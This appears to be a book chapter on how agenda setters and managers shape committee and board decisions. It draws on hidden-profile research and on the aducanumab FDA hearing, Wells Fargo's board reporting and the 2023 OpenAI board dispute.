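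One explanation is that people hear new arguments. Suppose there are seven good arguments for taking a risk and three against it, and each member has thought of only a few. Most of the arguments that come up in the meeting will favour the risk, so members will leave with more reasons for it than they brought. Another is social comparison. People like to hold the view their group admires, perhaps slightly more strongly than the average member does, and they find out where the average is only during the discussion.

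Either process can amplify the effect of a slanted paper. If the wording makes most members lean towards the gamble before they meet, discussion gives them more reasons to choose it. An agenda setter therefore doesn't have to win over every member in advance, because a modest lean in most of them may be enough.

### Facts that only one member knows

All these groups had the same facts. One of the best arguments for giving a decision to several people is that they know different things, but groups often fail to use this advantage.

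Imagine that Ueda, Varga and Weiss must choose between a northern and a southern site for a clinic. The northern site has four advantages and the southern one has three, all equally important. A secretary who prefers the southern site gives the members these facts:

| Member | Advantages of the northern site | Advantages of the southern site |
|---|---|---|
| Ueda | Cheap land, near the bus station | Good parking, quiet street, modern building |
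| Varga | Cheap land, no flood risk | Good parking, quiet street, modern building |
| Weiss | Cheap land, room to expand | Good parking, quiet street, modern building |

Each member sees three advantages for the southern site and two for the northern one. Together they have enough information to see that the northern site is better, but no member does alone. Psychologists call this a hidden profile and have since used it to test AI facilitators as well as people.

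In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of students to choose among candidates for student president. When every member had all the facts, 83 per cent of groups chose the best candidate, but only about 18 per cent did when the facts in that candidate's favour were scattered among members. Stasser and Titus proposed that members talk mainly about what they all already know and what supports the choice they arrived with.

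Probability would account for part of this. Suppose anyone who knows a fact has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning it. A fact that all three members know will come up 66 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7³), but a fact that only Weiss knows will come up 30 per cent of the time. Adding members widens the difference, because a fact known to six people would come up 88 per cent of the time. For even two members to learn all four advantages of the northern site, all three scattered facts must come up, and the chance of that is 0.3³, or less than 3 per cent.

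Studies of hidden profiles have produced much more consistent results than studies of framing in groups. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies, with 3,189 groups, in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2011). Groups mentioned far more of the information that all members had than of the information that was scattered among them, a difference of about two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which everyone had all the facts. It made no difference whether groups met in person or communicated by computer.

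Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on facts that all three members knew, but their decisions were better only when they discussed more of the facts that not all of them knew.

People may hear the relevant facts and still decide badly. Milch and colleagues describe an experiment by Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt in which people read a transcript of a group's discussion. Those who had already studied the case and formed a preference made worse decisions than those who had no prior information. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, add that groups also fail because members may have too much to remember and because they tend to recall whatever supports their first impression.

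### Choosing who receives which fact

In a hidden profile study, the experimenters distribute facts so that the ones everyone shares point to the wrong answer, as a manipulative secretary would. Scattered knowledge often does no harm without this arrangement, so the experiments are a poor guide to how often ordinary committees go wrong by accident, but a much better guide to what someone can achieve by choosing who learns what.

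Scattering facts among members is also easier to defend than withholding them. The clinic's secretary can show that the board received all seven advantages, that each was true and that every member got the same number. Even if an investigator compared all three sets of papers, the secretary could innocently explain the differences as specialisation, since it is natural to send the flood report to the member who knows about drainage.

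The secretary would also benefit from asking for members' preferences before the meeting, which would encourage them to defend those preferences during it. Calling the decision a matter of judgement could help too, by discouraging a search for missing facts. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, students who discussed a murder mystery found the culprit more often if they believed they had enough evidence to solve it than if they believed they could only make a judgement.

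Whether panel members know one another may also matter. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, gave another mystery to groups of strangers and to groups that included people who knew one another. Strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but groups with acquaintances did best when the clues were split among the members. The strangers tended to add up their opinions, while people who knew each other pooled what they knew. A panel that an agency assembles for one meeting is more like the groups of strangers, so it has more reason to insist that every member receive the same papers.

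Sending everyone everything is the obvious defence, but it is less useful when there is too much to read. If the papers run to a thousand pages, members will either read different parts, which scatters the facts again, or rely on the same summary, whose author then decides which facts they share. A short list of who received what would let Ueda ask Weiss about the room to expand. Having members report their facts before anyone states a preference would also help, because the first opinions in a meeting influence which facts people think are worth mentioning.

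## The aducanumab hearing: evidence prepared by the company under review

Even when every committee member receives the same papers, it matters who writes them. In November 2020 eleven outside experts met to advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen, which wanted to sell the drug, had written much of their main briefing document with FDA staff. The experts rejected the case for the drug. Seven months later the FDA approved the drug on grounds it had not asked the experts to consider.

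### Two identical trials with opposite results

Aducanumab removes amyloid beta, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Researchers had long hoped that removing it would slow the disease, but Public Citizen's *Letter to the FDA Regarding the Review of Biogen’s BLA for Aducanumab* (2020) counts 22 earlier drugs that targeted amyloid and failed. The letter, from a consumer group that opposed approval, quotes the briefing papers and the hearing at length.

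Biogen ran two large trials of the same design, Study 301 and Study 302. Each enrolled about 1,650 people in the early stages of the disease and compared a low dose and a high dose with a placebo. In March 2019 Biogen stopped both, because an analysis at roughly the halfway point had suggested that neither was likely to succeed. When the company added the data that had come in since that analysis, the high-dose results looked like this:

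| | Study 301 | Study 302 |
|---|---|---|
| High dose compared with placebo, on an 18-point dementia scale | Slightly worse | 0.39 points better |
| Chance of a difference at least this large if the drug did nothing | 83% | 1% |

The FDA's clinical reviewers believed the result of Study 302 and looked for reasons why Study 301 had failed. They found two. Study 301's high-dose group included a few patients who declined unusually fast, and fewer patients in Study 301 than in Study 302 had received the full dose for long. This second difference arose because Biogen had at first given a lower dose to carriers of a gene variant that made side effects more likely, and Study 301 was further along when the company raised their dose.

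Tristan Massie, the FDA statistician who reviewed the trials, thought Study 302 could just as well be the fluke. If a drug does nothing, each trial has a 5 per cent chance of producing a statistically significant result, so the chance that at least one of two trials does is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 per cent. Massie also objected to searching Study 301 for patients who resembled those in Study 302. Random assignment makes the groups in a trial comparable, and selecting patients afterwards can undo that.

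Scott Emerson, a biostatistician on the committee, applied similar arithmetic to the result itself. Study 302's p-value was 1.2 per cent, but if the drug had no effect, the chance that the better of two trials would do this well is 1 − 0.988², or 2.4 per cent. That is still below the usual 5 per cent threshold, so the correction alone doesn't discredit Study 302's result. The bigger problem is Study 301, which Emerson thought deserved equal weight. Averaging the two trials would cut the estimated benefit to less than 0.2 points on an 18-point scale.

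### Who wrote the briefing document

In June 2019, three months after the trials stopped, the FDA and Biogen agreed to analyse the data together. Staff of the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce later counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between them over the following year (*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval*, 2022). The staff found no official record, beyond scheduling messages, for 66 of the calls and emails.

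FDA statisticians at first took part in the working group. According to the FDA's internal review, which the House committees published in *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022), the clinical team stopped inviting them around October 2019, when the analysis turned to explaining Study 301. That same month, the FDA told Biogen that the evidence pointed towards full approval. The statisticians also recalled that Billy Dunn, who headed the FDA's neuroscience office, told them in 2020 that they did not have to review Study 301.

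The FDA normally gives a committee two briefing documents, one by the company and one by the agency's own reviewers. Before aducanumab, it had used a joint document only nine times, all for cancer drugs, to avoid repeating facts. The cancer office told the internal reviewers that it would have hesitated to use one where FDA staff disagreed. The neuroscience office used one for aducanumab despite such disagreement. The statisticians learned of it when they received a draft, two or three days before their comments were due.

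The document alternated between sections labeled as the applicant's position and boxes labeled as the FDA's, but the two were not written independently. FDA staff had shown Biogen drafts of the agency's responses, and in October 2020 they also asked Biogen to move a paragraph that the FDA had written for its own section into the company's. A reader unaware of this would naturally take agreement between the two as a sign that the agency had checked the company's work and found it sound.

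Public Citizen's page references show how much space each side received in the packet:

| Part of the packet | Pages |
|---|---|
| Joint document | 139 |
| – Biogen's account of Study 302 | 18 |
| – Biogen's account of Study 301 | 4 |
| Appended review by the FDA's clinical reviewer, in favour of the drug | 105 |
| Appended review by Massie, against it | 97 |

Every member could therefore read Massie's objections, which began on page 247 of the file, but Public Citizen found no hint of them in the joint document. The FDA's internal reviewers were milder in their criticism, but agreed that the document did not give the two views equal weight and that its opening pages favoured approval.

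The meeting also favored Biogen's case. The FDA had posted a recorded talk by Massie online two days earlier, but Massie had no slot at the meeting itself. Biogen's Samantha Budd Haeberlein spoke for about 40 minutes and Dunn for about 48. Dunn told the committee that Study 302, considered on its own, would appear to be "a home run".

The presenters also favoured percentages. In Study 302, patients on the high dose declined 22 per cent less than those on the placebo, which sounds like much more than the same difference given as 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. Aaron Kesselheim, a committee member from Harvard Medical School, raised this point during the discussion.

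### Eight questions and four votes

The FDA wrote eight questions for the committee, in four pairs. Each pair consisted of a discussion topic followed by a vote of yes, no or uncertain. The table shortens the wording in the FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020) and adds the vote results reported in *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* (Oakes, 2020).

| Question put to the vote | Yes | No | Uncertain |
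|---|---|---|---|
| Does Study 302, viewed without regard for Study 301, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does Study 103, a small early trial, provide supportive evidence that it works? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Has Biogen presented strong evidence of an effect on the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| In light of the exploratory analyses, Study 103 and the biological evidence, is it reasonable to consider Study 302 as primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

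Someone who wanted the committee to vote yes would have good reason to put the questions in this order. In the first vote, members had to set aside Study 301, the trial that failed. In the next two, they could add support for the trial that succeeded. They did not discuss Study 301 until the seventh question, after three votes, and by then a member who had voted yes each time would have found it awkward to say no. If the committee had first considered what the two trials showed together, it would have started from one success and one failure.

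The wording of the questions was slanted in the same direction. The last question referred to "the understanding provided by the exploratory analyses", although the main dispute was whether those analyses had provided any understanding. It also asked only whether it was reasonable to rely on Study 302. None of the eight questions asked whether the FDA should approve the drug or whether its benefits outweighed its risks.

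The flying club's agenda worked because members answered each question as it came, which this committee refused to do. Michael Gold, the non-voting industry representative, said he could not see how to separate two trials of identical design. Gold worked for another drug company, AbbVie, so his objection would be hard to attribute to hostility towards industry. Joel Perlmutter, a neurologist, called the first discussion topic artificial. The member who voted yes when asked about Study 302 alone did not vote yes on the last question, which brought Study 301 back in.

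Members criticised the evidence just as sharply. Emerson compared Biogen's analysis to firing at a barn and then painting a target around the bullet holes. Biogen and the FDA chose many of their analyses after seeing which trial had succeeded, whereas the prosecutor in the theory of designed tests chooses the test before seeing the result. Caleb Alexander, an epidemiologist, wanted separate documents from Biogen and the FDA, or at least one in which the company commented on the FDA's review instead of the reverse.

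The prepared evidence fell far short of winning the vote. One reason is that it relied on emphasis and left nothing out. Every member had Massie's full review, and at least three thanked him for it, whereas in the clinic example each member lacked facts that the others had. The committee also included people who could follow and judge a 97-page statistical argument. A panel without a biostatistician, or one that had received only the joint document, might have voted differently. One hearing can't show how often panels recognize a slanted paper.

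Informed people could disagree with Massie. The FDA's clinical pharmacologists thought it extremely unlikely that chance had produced the whole pattern of results across the three trials. Massie had found little connection between how much amyloid individual patients lost and how they fared, but the pharmacologists answered that such comparisons can mislead even when the link is strong across a population. The statisticians replied that the pharmacologists had badly underestimated the chance of a false positive. A fair summary would have set out this argument, but the committee had to piece it together from the appendices.

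### The question the committee never got

Before deciding, the FDA took the application to an internal council of senior staff in March and April 2021. Most members also thought the evidence fell short of the standard for approval, and most recommended a third trial. One senior leader suggested accelerated approval, a different legal route, but the minutes record no further discussion of whether it suited aducanumab, because nobody had presented it as an option.

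Less than three weeks after the council's last meeting, the head of the FDA's drug centre and several other senior officials backed accelerated approval. The director of biostatistics dissented, arguing that the evidence did not support any kind of approval. The FDA told Biogen on 28 April that it was considering accelerated approval and approved the drug on 7 June.

Standard approval requires substantial evidence that a drug helps patients. For accelerated approval, a company can instead show an effect on a substitute measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and must then run another trial to confirm it. The FDA chose amyloid plaque as the substitute. This changed the questions on which approval depended:

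| Question | What the committee had decided |
|---|---|
| Does the drug slow patients' decline? | Found the evidence inadequate |
| Does it affect the biology of the disease, including amyloid? | Five yes, six uncertain |
| Is removing amyloid reasonably likely to slow patients' decline? | Never asked |

Members could have discussed the third question uninvited, but they had little reason to. Dunn had told them at the hearing that the FDA was not using amyloid as a substitute for evidence that the drug worked. In its 2018 guidance, the agency had said there was no sufficiently reliable evidence to support that use.

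After the approval, Dunn (2021) explained the decision to the committee's chairman in a memorandum, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease*. Dunn acknowledged that accelerated approval had not been directly discussed at the hearing, because the discussion had focused on the evidence of benefit to patients. Dunn added that this route exists for drugs whose benefit remains uncertain.

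The committee's doubts were therefore consistent with the case for approval. The FDA would have had to contradict a vote of ten against and none in favour to grant standard approval. Changing the question allowed it to approve the drug while accepting that the trials left the benefit uncertain.

From the records, officials seem more likely to have improvised this than to have planned it from the start. Dunn's office had listed accelerated approval as one of five possible outcomes in June 2019, long before the hearing, but the FDA's leaders told the House investigators that they turned to it only after the internal council responded unfavourably. Even so, the committee had no more say over the new question than if officials had deliberately withheld it.

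The FDA had a reason to look at amyloid again. It told House investigators that it had relied partly on trials of two other drugs that remove amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, and that some of these data were not available in November 2020. The House staff noted that Biogen and its partner had presented lecanemab results in 2018, though the full results were not published until April 2021. New evidence could justify a new question, but it was also a good reason to call the committee back. The law did not require another hearing, which would have delayed a drug that some patients badly wanted.

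Nobody knows how the committee would have voted. Three of its members resigned in protest within weeks of the approval, including Kesselheim, who called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". But five of the eleven voters had accepted that the drug affected the disease's biology, and a majority might conceivably have accepted amyloid as a predictor after seeing the newer trials.

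### Replies, findings and withdrawal

The FDA's internal reviewers found nothing inappropriate in the contacts with Biogen before the company filed its application. They reasoned that working closely with the company was consistent with FDA policy because Alzheimer's patients had few options and Dunn thought Study 302 might be a great success. House staff replied that the agency had agreed to collaborate before doing the analysis needed to tell whether Dunn was right. Biogen had never hidden the collaboration, and in October 2019 it had told investors about its consultations with the FDA.

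The two investigations agreed about the joint document. The internal reviewers concluded that it was inappropriate given how much FDA staff disagreed, and that the agency should use joint documents only when its staff share a view of the data. The House staff recommended a formal protocol for such documents and proper records of all substantive contacts with companies. In August 2022, the FDA told the House staff that it was still carrying out similar recommendations.

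Aducanumab sold poorly after it was approved. Biogen had forecast peak sales of $18 billion a year and set an initial price of $56,000 per patient, but it took in only $3 million in 2021. Several large hospitals declined to offer the drug. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted coverage to patients in approved studies. The hospitals and Medicare could ask their own question, whether the drug was worth giving or paying for, and the FDA did not control how they framed it.

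In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would give up the drug and end the trial meant to confirm its benefit, which the FDA had given it until August 2029 to complete. Accelerated approval had postponed the question of whether the drug helped patients, which the committee had answered in 2020, and Biogen dropped the drug before the trial could resolve it.

### What agreement rates can't measure

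The FDA does not have to follow its committees' advice, though Oakes notes that it usually does. The agency and a committee may agree because they see the same evidence, so their frequent agreement does not prove that committees have a lot of influence.

Suppose an agency takes 100 drugs to committees and acts in line with 90 of the votes. If it had already reached the same conclusion as the committee in 85 cases, only 15 votes went against its own view, and it followed five of them. Its agreement rate is 90 per cent, but it followed only a third of the votes that could have changed its mind. Measuring a committee's influence therefore requires knowing what the agency thought before each hearing. For aducanumab, the record is unusually clear, because the FDA's clinical reviewers had published their favourable view in advance.

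This case is hard to classify in a count of how often the FDA follows its committees' advice. The committee voted that Study 302 should not serve as primary evidence that the drug worked, and the FDA then approved the drug on other evidence. Most people would call that a departure from the committee's advice, but an official could argue that the FDA had accepted the vote. The classification would depend on how the FDA had worded the questions it put to the committee.

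Citeline's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong* reports that FDA reviewers made an extensive effort after the hearing to counter or discount the committee's criticisms. Advisers' only real power here is to make a decision embarrassing, and that power weakens when the agency both chooses the question and responds last to their answers, even though the agency may well be right to argue with them.

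### Replacing the members

The aducanumab committee resisted the case presented to it partly because of who its members were. An official who expects such resistance can try to change a committee's membership instead, and a dispute over membership has stopped another US health panel from meeting.

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends which vaccines Americans should receive and when. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 of its members and began appointing replacements. Kennedy, a long-standing critic of vaccines, accused the old committee of having conflicts of interest and rubber-stamping new vaccines.

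The American Academy of Pediatrics and others sued, arguing that the changes to the panel and to the vaccine schedule violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026) reported that a federal district judge ruled against the government in March 2026 and blocked Kennedy's appointees from serving.

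The government appealed, and the First Circuit Court of Appeals in Boston heard the case on 6 October 2026. Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* reported that judges were puzzled by parts of the lower court's order, and that one could not tell what legal authority the order rested on.

Elected governments need some say over their advisers, and a committee whose members have ties to the companies it reviews deserves scrutiny. But if an official can replace every member at once, the public learns very little from the committee's agreement with that official. Members can't guard against such a replacement by reading closely and asking sharp questions, which is how the aducanumab committee protected itself from a slanted document.

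Blocking the appointments has also left the panel unable to consider questions about vaccines until the lawsuit over its membership ends. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, reported the government's argument that the ruling was keeping the committee from meeting at all, because the courts might also block anyone else Kennedy appointed.

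## Wells Fargo and OpenAI: boards informed by the managers they supervise

The committee that rejected aducanumab could check the company's case against a dissenting review by the FDA's own statistician. Company directors often have no comparable source. The managers they supervise write most of the board's papers, decide who presents them and know far more about the business than a part-time director can. When directors of Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, asked how many employees had lost their jobs for abusing the sales system, they received a number less than a tenth of the true one. OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive because they thought he was not being candid with them, but he returned to the job within five days.

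### Sales goals that fed on bad sales

Carrie Tolstedt ran Wells Fargo's retail arm, the Community Bank, from 2007 to 2016. It judged its staff by how many accounts, cards and other products they sold. Wells Fargo's independent directors, working with the law firm Shearman & Sterling, reported in the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) that the Community Bank's leaders set goals they expected only half the regions to meet. Staff who fell short risked criticism or dismissal.

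Wells Fargo admitted that its staff had opened millions of unauthorised or fraudulent accounts and other products between 2002 and 2016, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Wells Fargo Executive Agrees to Plead Guilty to Obstructing Bank Examination*. Some employees moved a customer's money into a new account to make the account look used, and others changed customers' phone numbers so that the bank's surveyors could not reach them.

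Each year's goal was based on the previous year's sales, including sales of products customers didn't want. Suppose a branch sells 1,000 products, 100 of them unwanted, and its goal rises by 10 per cent a year. If customers still want only 900, staff must make 200 unwanted sales the next year and 310 the year after to meet the goal. Regional managers made this argument to Tolstedt's team, which saw it as an attempt to negotiate lower goals.

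### What the directors heard

Since at least 2002, the board's audit committee had received papers that mentioned sales abuses. But one of the two reports that mentioned them ran to between 50 and 150 pages a quarter, and the abuses appeared alongside matters such as embezzlement and false expense claims. From 2005 until 2014, the papers' executive overview mentioned the abuses only twice. A manager could truthfully have said that the directors had been told, although nothing in the papers would have led the directors to ask about the abuses.

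After the Los Angeles Times reported on the abuses in December 2013, management began listing sales practices among the bank's notable risks. It rated them high from February 2014, then lowered the rating to medium a year later. In April 2015 Tolstedt told the board's risk committee that 93 per cent of branches had acceptable sales quality and that complaints to the ethics line had fallen by a tenth. The committee's chair, Enrique Hernandez, had wanted to know how big the problem was. In testimony quoted by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal regulator of national banks, he said members had left "no better informed than when we walked in".

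On 4 May 2015 the Los Angeles City Attorney sued Wells Fargo, and Hernandez called for another presentation. John Stumpf, the chief executive, read a draft and told its writers that the committee would probably want to know how many employees the bank had dismissed, and what percentage of the staff that was. A revised draft said that about 1 per cent of the regional bank's employees had lost their jobs over sales violations in 2013 and 2014. The figure was then removed during a phone call between managers and lawyers.

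The call participants whom investigators interviewed all said they could not remember that discussion. The investigators concluded from emails that Claudia Russ Anderson, the Community Bank's risk officer, had most likely argued, with Tolstedt's support, that the figure was unreliable. The head of internal investigations had defended the data. His unit had counted 1,229 dismissals and resignations over sales practices in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014, a total of 2,522.

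| Date | Who learned it | Number of employees |
|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Risk committee | 230, from an investigation in 2013 and 2014 |
| May 2016 | Audit committee | 1,327 in 2014 and 960 in 2015 |
| September 2016 | Directors generally, from the bank's settlements with regulators | About 5,300 from January 2011 to March 2016 |

The figure of 230 was accurate for the investigation it described, but several directors said they came away thinking the total was between 200 and 300, mostly in Southern California. In the model where a company can hide its safety score, the panel protects itself by treating silence as a bad sign. By the same reasoning, Wells Fargo's risk committee, which had asked for the total, should have been suspicious when it didn't arrive. But the committee received a smaller, accurate number instead, so nothing appeared to be missing.

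The directors then made at least one decision while believing the wrong number. In February 2016, when the board's human resources committee set Tolstedt's pay for 2015, its members still thought there had been about 230 dismissals. Some objected to treating her like the other senior executives, but Stumpf insisted and the committee gave way.

### What a count of dismissals measures

The right number might not have alarmed everyone. Stumpf had known since late 2013 that about 1,000 people a year, or 1 per cent, were losing their jobs, and he took this to mean that the other 99 per cent were behaving properly. In 2025, Russ Anderson told American Banker, in *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*, that 5,300 dismissals came to less than one employee per branch per year. She was right, since Wells Fargo had 6,000 branches and dismissed about one employee a year for every six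 of them.

Both comparisons use dismissals to measure misconduct, but the number of dismissals also depends on how hard a bank looks for it. In July 2014, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, the Community Bank was investigating only the most extreme 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of employees whose activity looked suspicious. For the investigation behind the figure of 230, the bank had identified possible offenders using a threshold of 50 improper changes to customers' phone numbers in three months.

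Raising such a threshold makes the next board report look better without anyone altering a number. Hernandez vigorously questioned this threshold at the May meeting. That was better than asking for the total, because even the full count of 2,522 included only people the bank had caught.

### How the head of the retail bank limited what went upward

Deleting the 1 per cent figure was part of a longer pattern. Lisa Stevens, a regional executive, had discussed sales pressure with Michael Loughlin, the bank's chief risk officer. When Tolstedt found out, she told Stevens to stop speaking to him and to others outside the Community Bank. In 2012 Loughlin invited the Community Bank's head of personnel to talk to a senior risk committee about staff turnover. Tolstedt objected to Loughlin's questions and argued that the committee was meant to consider only risks to the whole enterprise.

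She could do this partly because of how Wells Fargo was organised. Risk officers answered mainly to the heads of the businesses they were checking. Loughlin had no power to order changes, and he depended on Russ Anderson, who reported to Tolstedt, for information about the Community Bank. Personnel staff, lawyers and auditors each saw some of the complaints and dealt with them one at a time, and nobody was responsible for reviewing them together.

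Managers also told directors less because they feared the regulator, the OCC, which often received the risk committee's papers too. According to the OCC's charges, Russ Anderson advised a colleague in April 2015 to add nothing to a document for the committee because the OCC would also read it, writing "I would prefer we keep it to a minimum". Managers might have been franker in a separate, private paper for the board, but the regulator would then have learned even less.

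The independent directors thought that Tolstedt and Russ Anderson had probably wanted freedom to fix the problem in their own way, and had not meant to encourage misconduct. On her lawyers' advice, Tolstedt refused to be interviewed.

### How far to trust the directors' account

Much of this story comes from directors explaining why they had not acted sooner. American Banker's *Report that cleared Wells Fargo board of misconduct gets a second look* points out that Shearman & Sterling was also defending the directors against a shareholder lawsuit over the same scandal, and that their report did not mention this. Lawyers for the bank's former chief auditor, whom the report had criticised, called this a conflict of interest. A person familiar with the firm's work denied any conflict and said that law enforcement agencies and regulators had been watching closely.

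The directors admitted some failings, such as accepting reports without detailed plans or ways to measure progress. In October 2017 a federal judge allowed the shareholders' suit to continue, finding it plausible that the board should have known about the fraud from warning signs. The parties later settled. The Federal Reserve criticised the board's oversight in 2018 and announced that the bank would replace four directors that year.

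However, there is evidence on the central point from outside the report. Tolstedt agreed in March 2023 to plead guilty to obstructing a bank examination. Courthouse News reported that, under the plea agreement, she acknowledged helping to prepare the 2015 memorandum for the board, knowing the OCC would receive it, and leaving out how many employees the bank had dismissed. She also left out how few of the suspicious cases the bank investigated. The crime was obstructing the regulator, so the plea doesn't establish that she broke any law by keeping the same facts from the directors.

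Compliance Week's *Ex-Wells Fargo exec dodges prison for fake accounts role* reported that Tolstedt received three years' probation, including six months of home confinement, and a $100,000 fine. She also paid the OCC $17 million and accepted a ban from banking.

In the OCC's other cases, its acting head ordered Russ Anderson in January 2025 to pay $10 million and two former audit executives to pay $8.5 million between them. All three appealed. The OCC then settled with the auditors for $100,000 and $50,000, and in October it settled with Russ Anderson without a payment and dropped her ban from the industry. She had always denied the charges, and because she settled, no appeals court ruled on them. The OCC maintained that all its cases were justified and put its total penalties from eleven executives at more than $43 million. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended its own enforcement action against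 the bank in March 2026, having lifted a cap on the bank's growth the year before.

### OpenAI's directors and Sam Altman

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Three of the board's six members worked at the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive, Greg Brockman, its president, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders removed Altman, announcing, without giving examples, that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board".

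More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, including Sutskever, who had changed his mind. Altman returned within five days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they had not prepared a case that staff and investors could judge.

Toner gave examples on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024. The journalist Keach Hagey added others in *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman.

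| Claim | Source | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Directors learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT | Toner | Toner's recollection. Altman said he disagreed "very significantly" with her account of events |
| Altman did not tell directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund | Toner | The ownership is on record. OpenAI called it temporary and said he had no financial interest in the fund |
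| Altman told directors that an internal safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4, when it had approved one | Hagey | Hagey's reporting. Toner has said more generally that he gave inaccurate accounts of safety procedures |
| Directors sat through a six-hour meeting without hearing that a test of GPT-4 in India had skipped safety approval | Hagey | Hagey's reporting. An employee reportedly told one of them in the hallway afterwards |

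The third claim, if true, involves a false statement. In the other three, Altman allegedly left something out, and each omission could have an innocent explanation. OpenAI had expected little from ChatGPT and released it as a research preview, so he may not have thought the launch worth a board discussion. Toner complained that such omissions had built up over years until the directors could no longer believe what Altman told them.

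### A memo from another manager

The directors got much of their evidence from Sutskever. In a deposition in October 2025, he said he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He sent it to the three outside directors as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

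Most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Sutskever conceded that he had not checked some of the claims with the people they concerned, and said he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. He also thought the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced.

The directors came to rely on two other managers to escape their dependence on Altman. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and he chose what went into the memo and which half of the board would read it. These facts don't show that the memo was wrong, but a board that receives such a document has the same reason to look for omissions as one that receives a slide deck from the chief executive. The directors acted before they had heard Altman's answer.

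### The replies and the trial

After Altman's return, OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, but OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024. According to the summary, trust had broken down and the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The summary also said that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the company's finances, and that it had wrongly moved quickly without a full inquiry.

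This does not establish that Altman was candid, since conduct can include a lack of candour without requiring dismissal, and the summary does not go through Toner's examples. The two directors who oversaw the review, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. They had good reason to want the matter closed, although, unlike Wells Fargo's directors, they were not judging their own past conduct. WilmerHale's lawyers had argued, on behalf of Wells Fargo's former auditor, that an inquiry can reflect the interests of those who commission it.

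In The Economist in May 2024, Taylor and Summers rejected the former directors' criticism. They wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact with the company.

Witnesses testified about these events under oath in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company of betraying its charitable purpose. This testimony is stronger evidence than a podcast, because witnesses face cross-examination and can be prosecuted for lying. But the jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, not whether Altman had misled the directors.

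The evidence about OpenAI is weaker than the evidence about Wells Fargo. At Wells Fargo, emails show that the 1 per cent figure was added to a draft and later removed, an internal unit had the correct total, and Tolstedt pleaded guilty. There are also documents at OpenAI, but the public knows about them mostly from people who took a side.

### How typical these boards were

Most boards never have a scandal that makes their records public. Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach obtained the board minutes of eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake, and analysed them in *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2013).

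| What the minutes recorded | Share of issues discussed |
|---|---|
| The board saw only one option | 99% |
| The board asked for more information or an update | 8% |
| The board took an initiative of its own | 8.1% |
| The board disagreed with the chief executive | 2.5% |

Like Oregon's voters, directors almost always had a single proposal to accept or reject. This doesn't necessarily mean they approved whatever managers wanted. A chief executive who expects resistance may change a proposal before the meeting, and the minutes would then record agreement. In 63 per cent of meetings the board did at least one of the things in the last three rows. The companies were also unusual because of their part-owner, and minutes contain only what someone chose to write down. Still, if directors ask for more information on only one issue in twelve, they depend heavily on what managers tell them unprompted.

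Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira explained in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007) why managers might share less information with a stricter board. Directors both advise and supervise the chief executive. A chief executive who shares information gets better advice, but also makes it easier for the board to overrule him or her.

Suppose a chief executive gains 4 points from good advice and loses 10 when overruled. Shareholders gain 5 points from the advice and 10 whenever an informed board steps in.

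| Board | Chance that it overrules once informed | Chief executive's gain from sharing | Does the chief executive share? | Shareholders' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 30% | 4 − 3 = 1 | Yes | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| Strict | 60% | 4 − 6 = −2 | No | 0 |

Shareholders do better with the friendly board, even though it intervenes half as often, because it has information to act on. Withholding information is a different problem from giving advice that nobody can check. Even if directors could verify everything a manager told them, the manager could still choose not to raise a subject.

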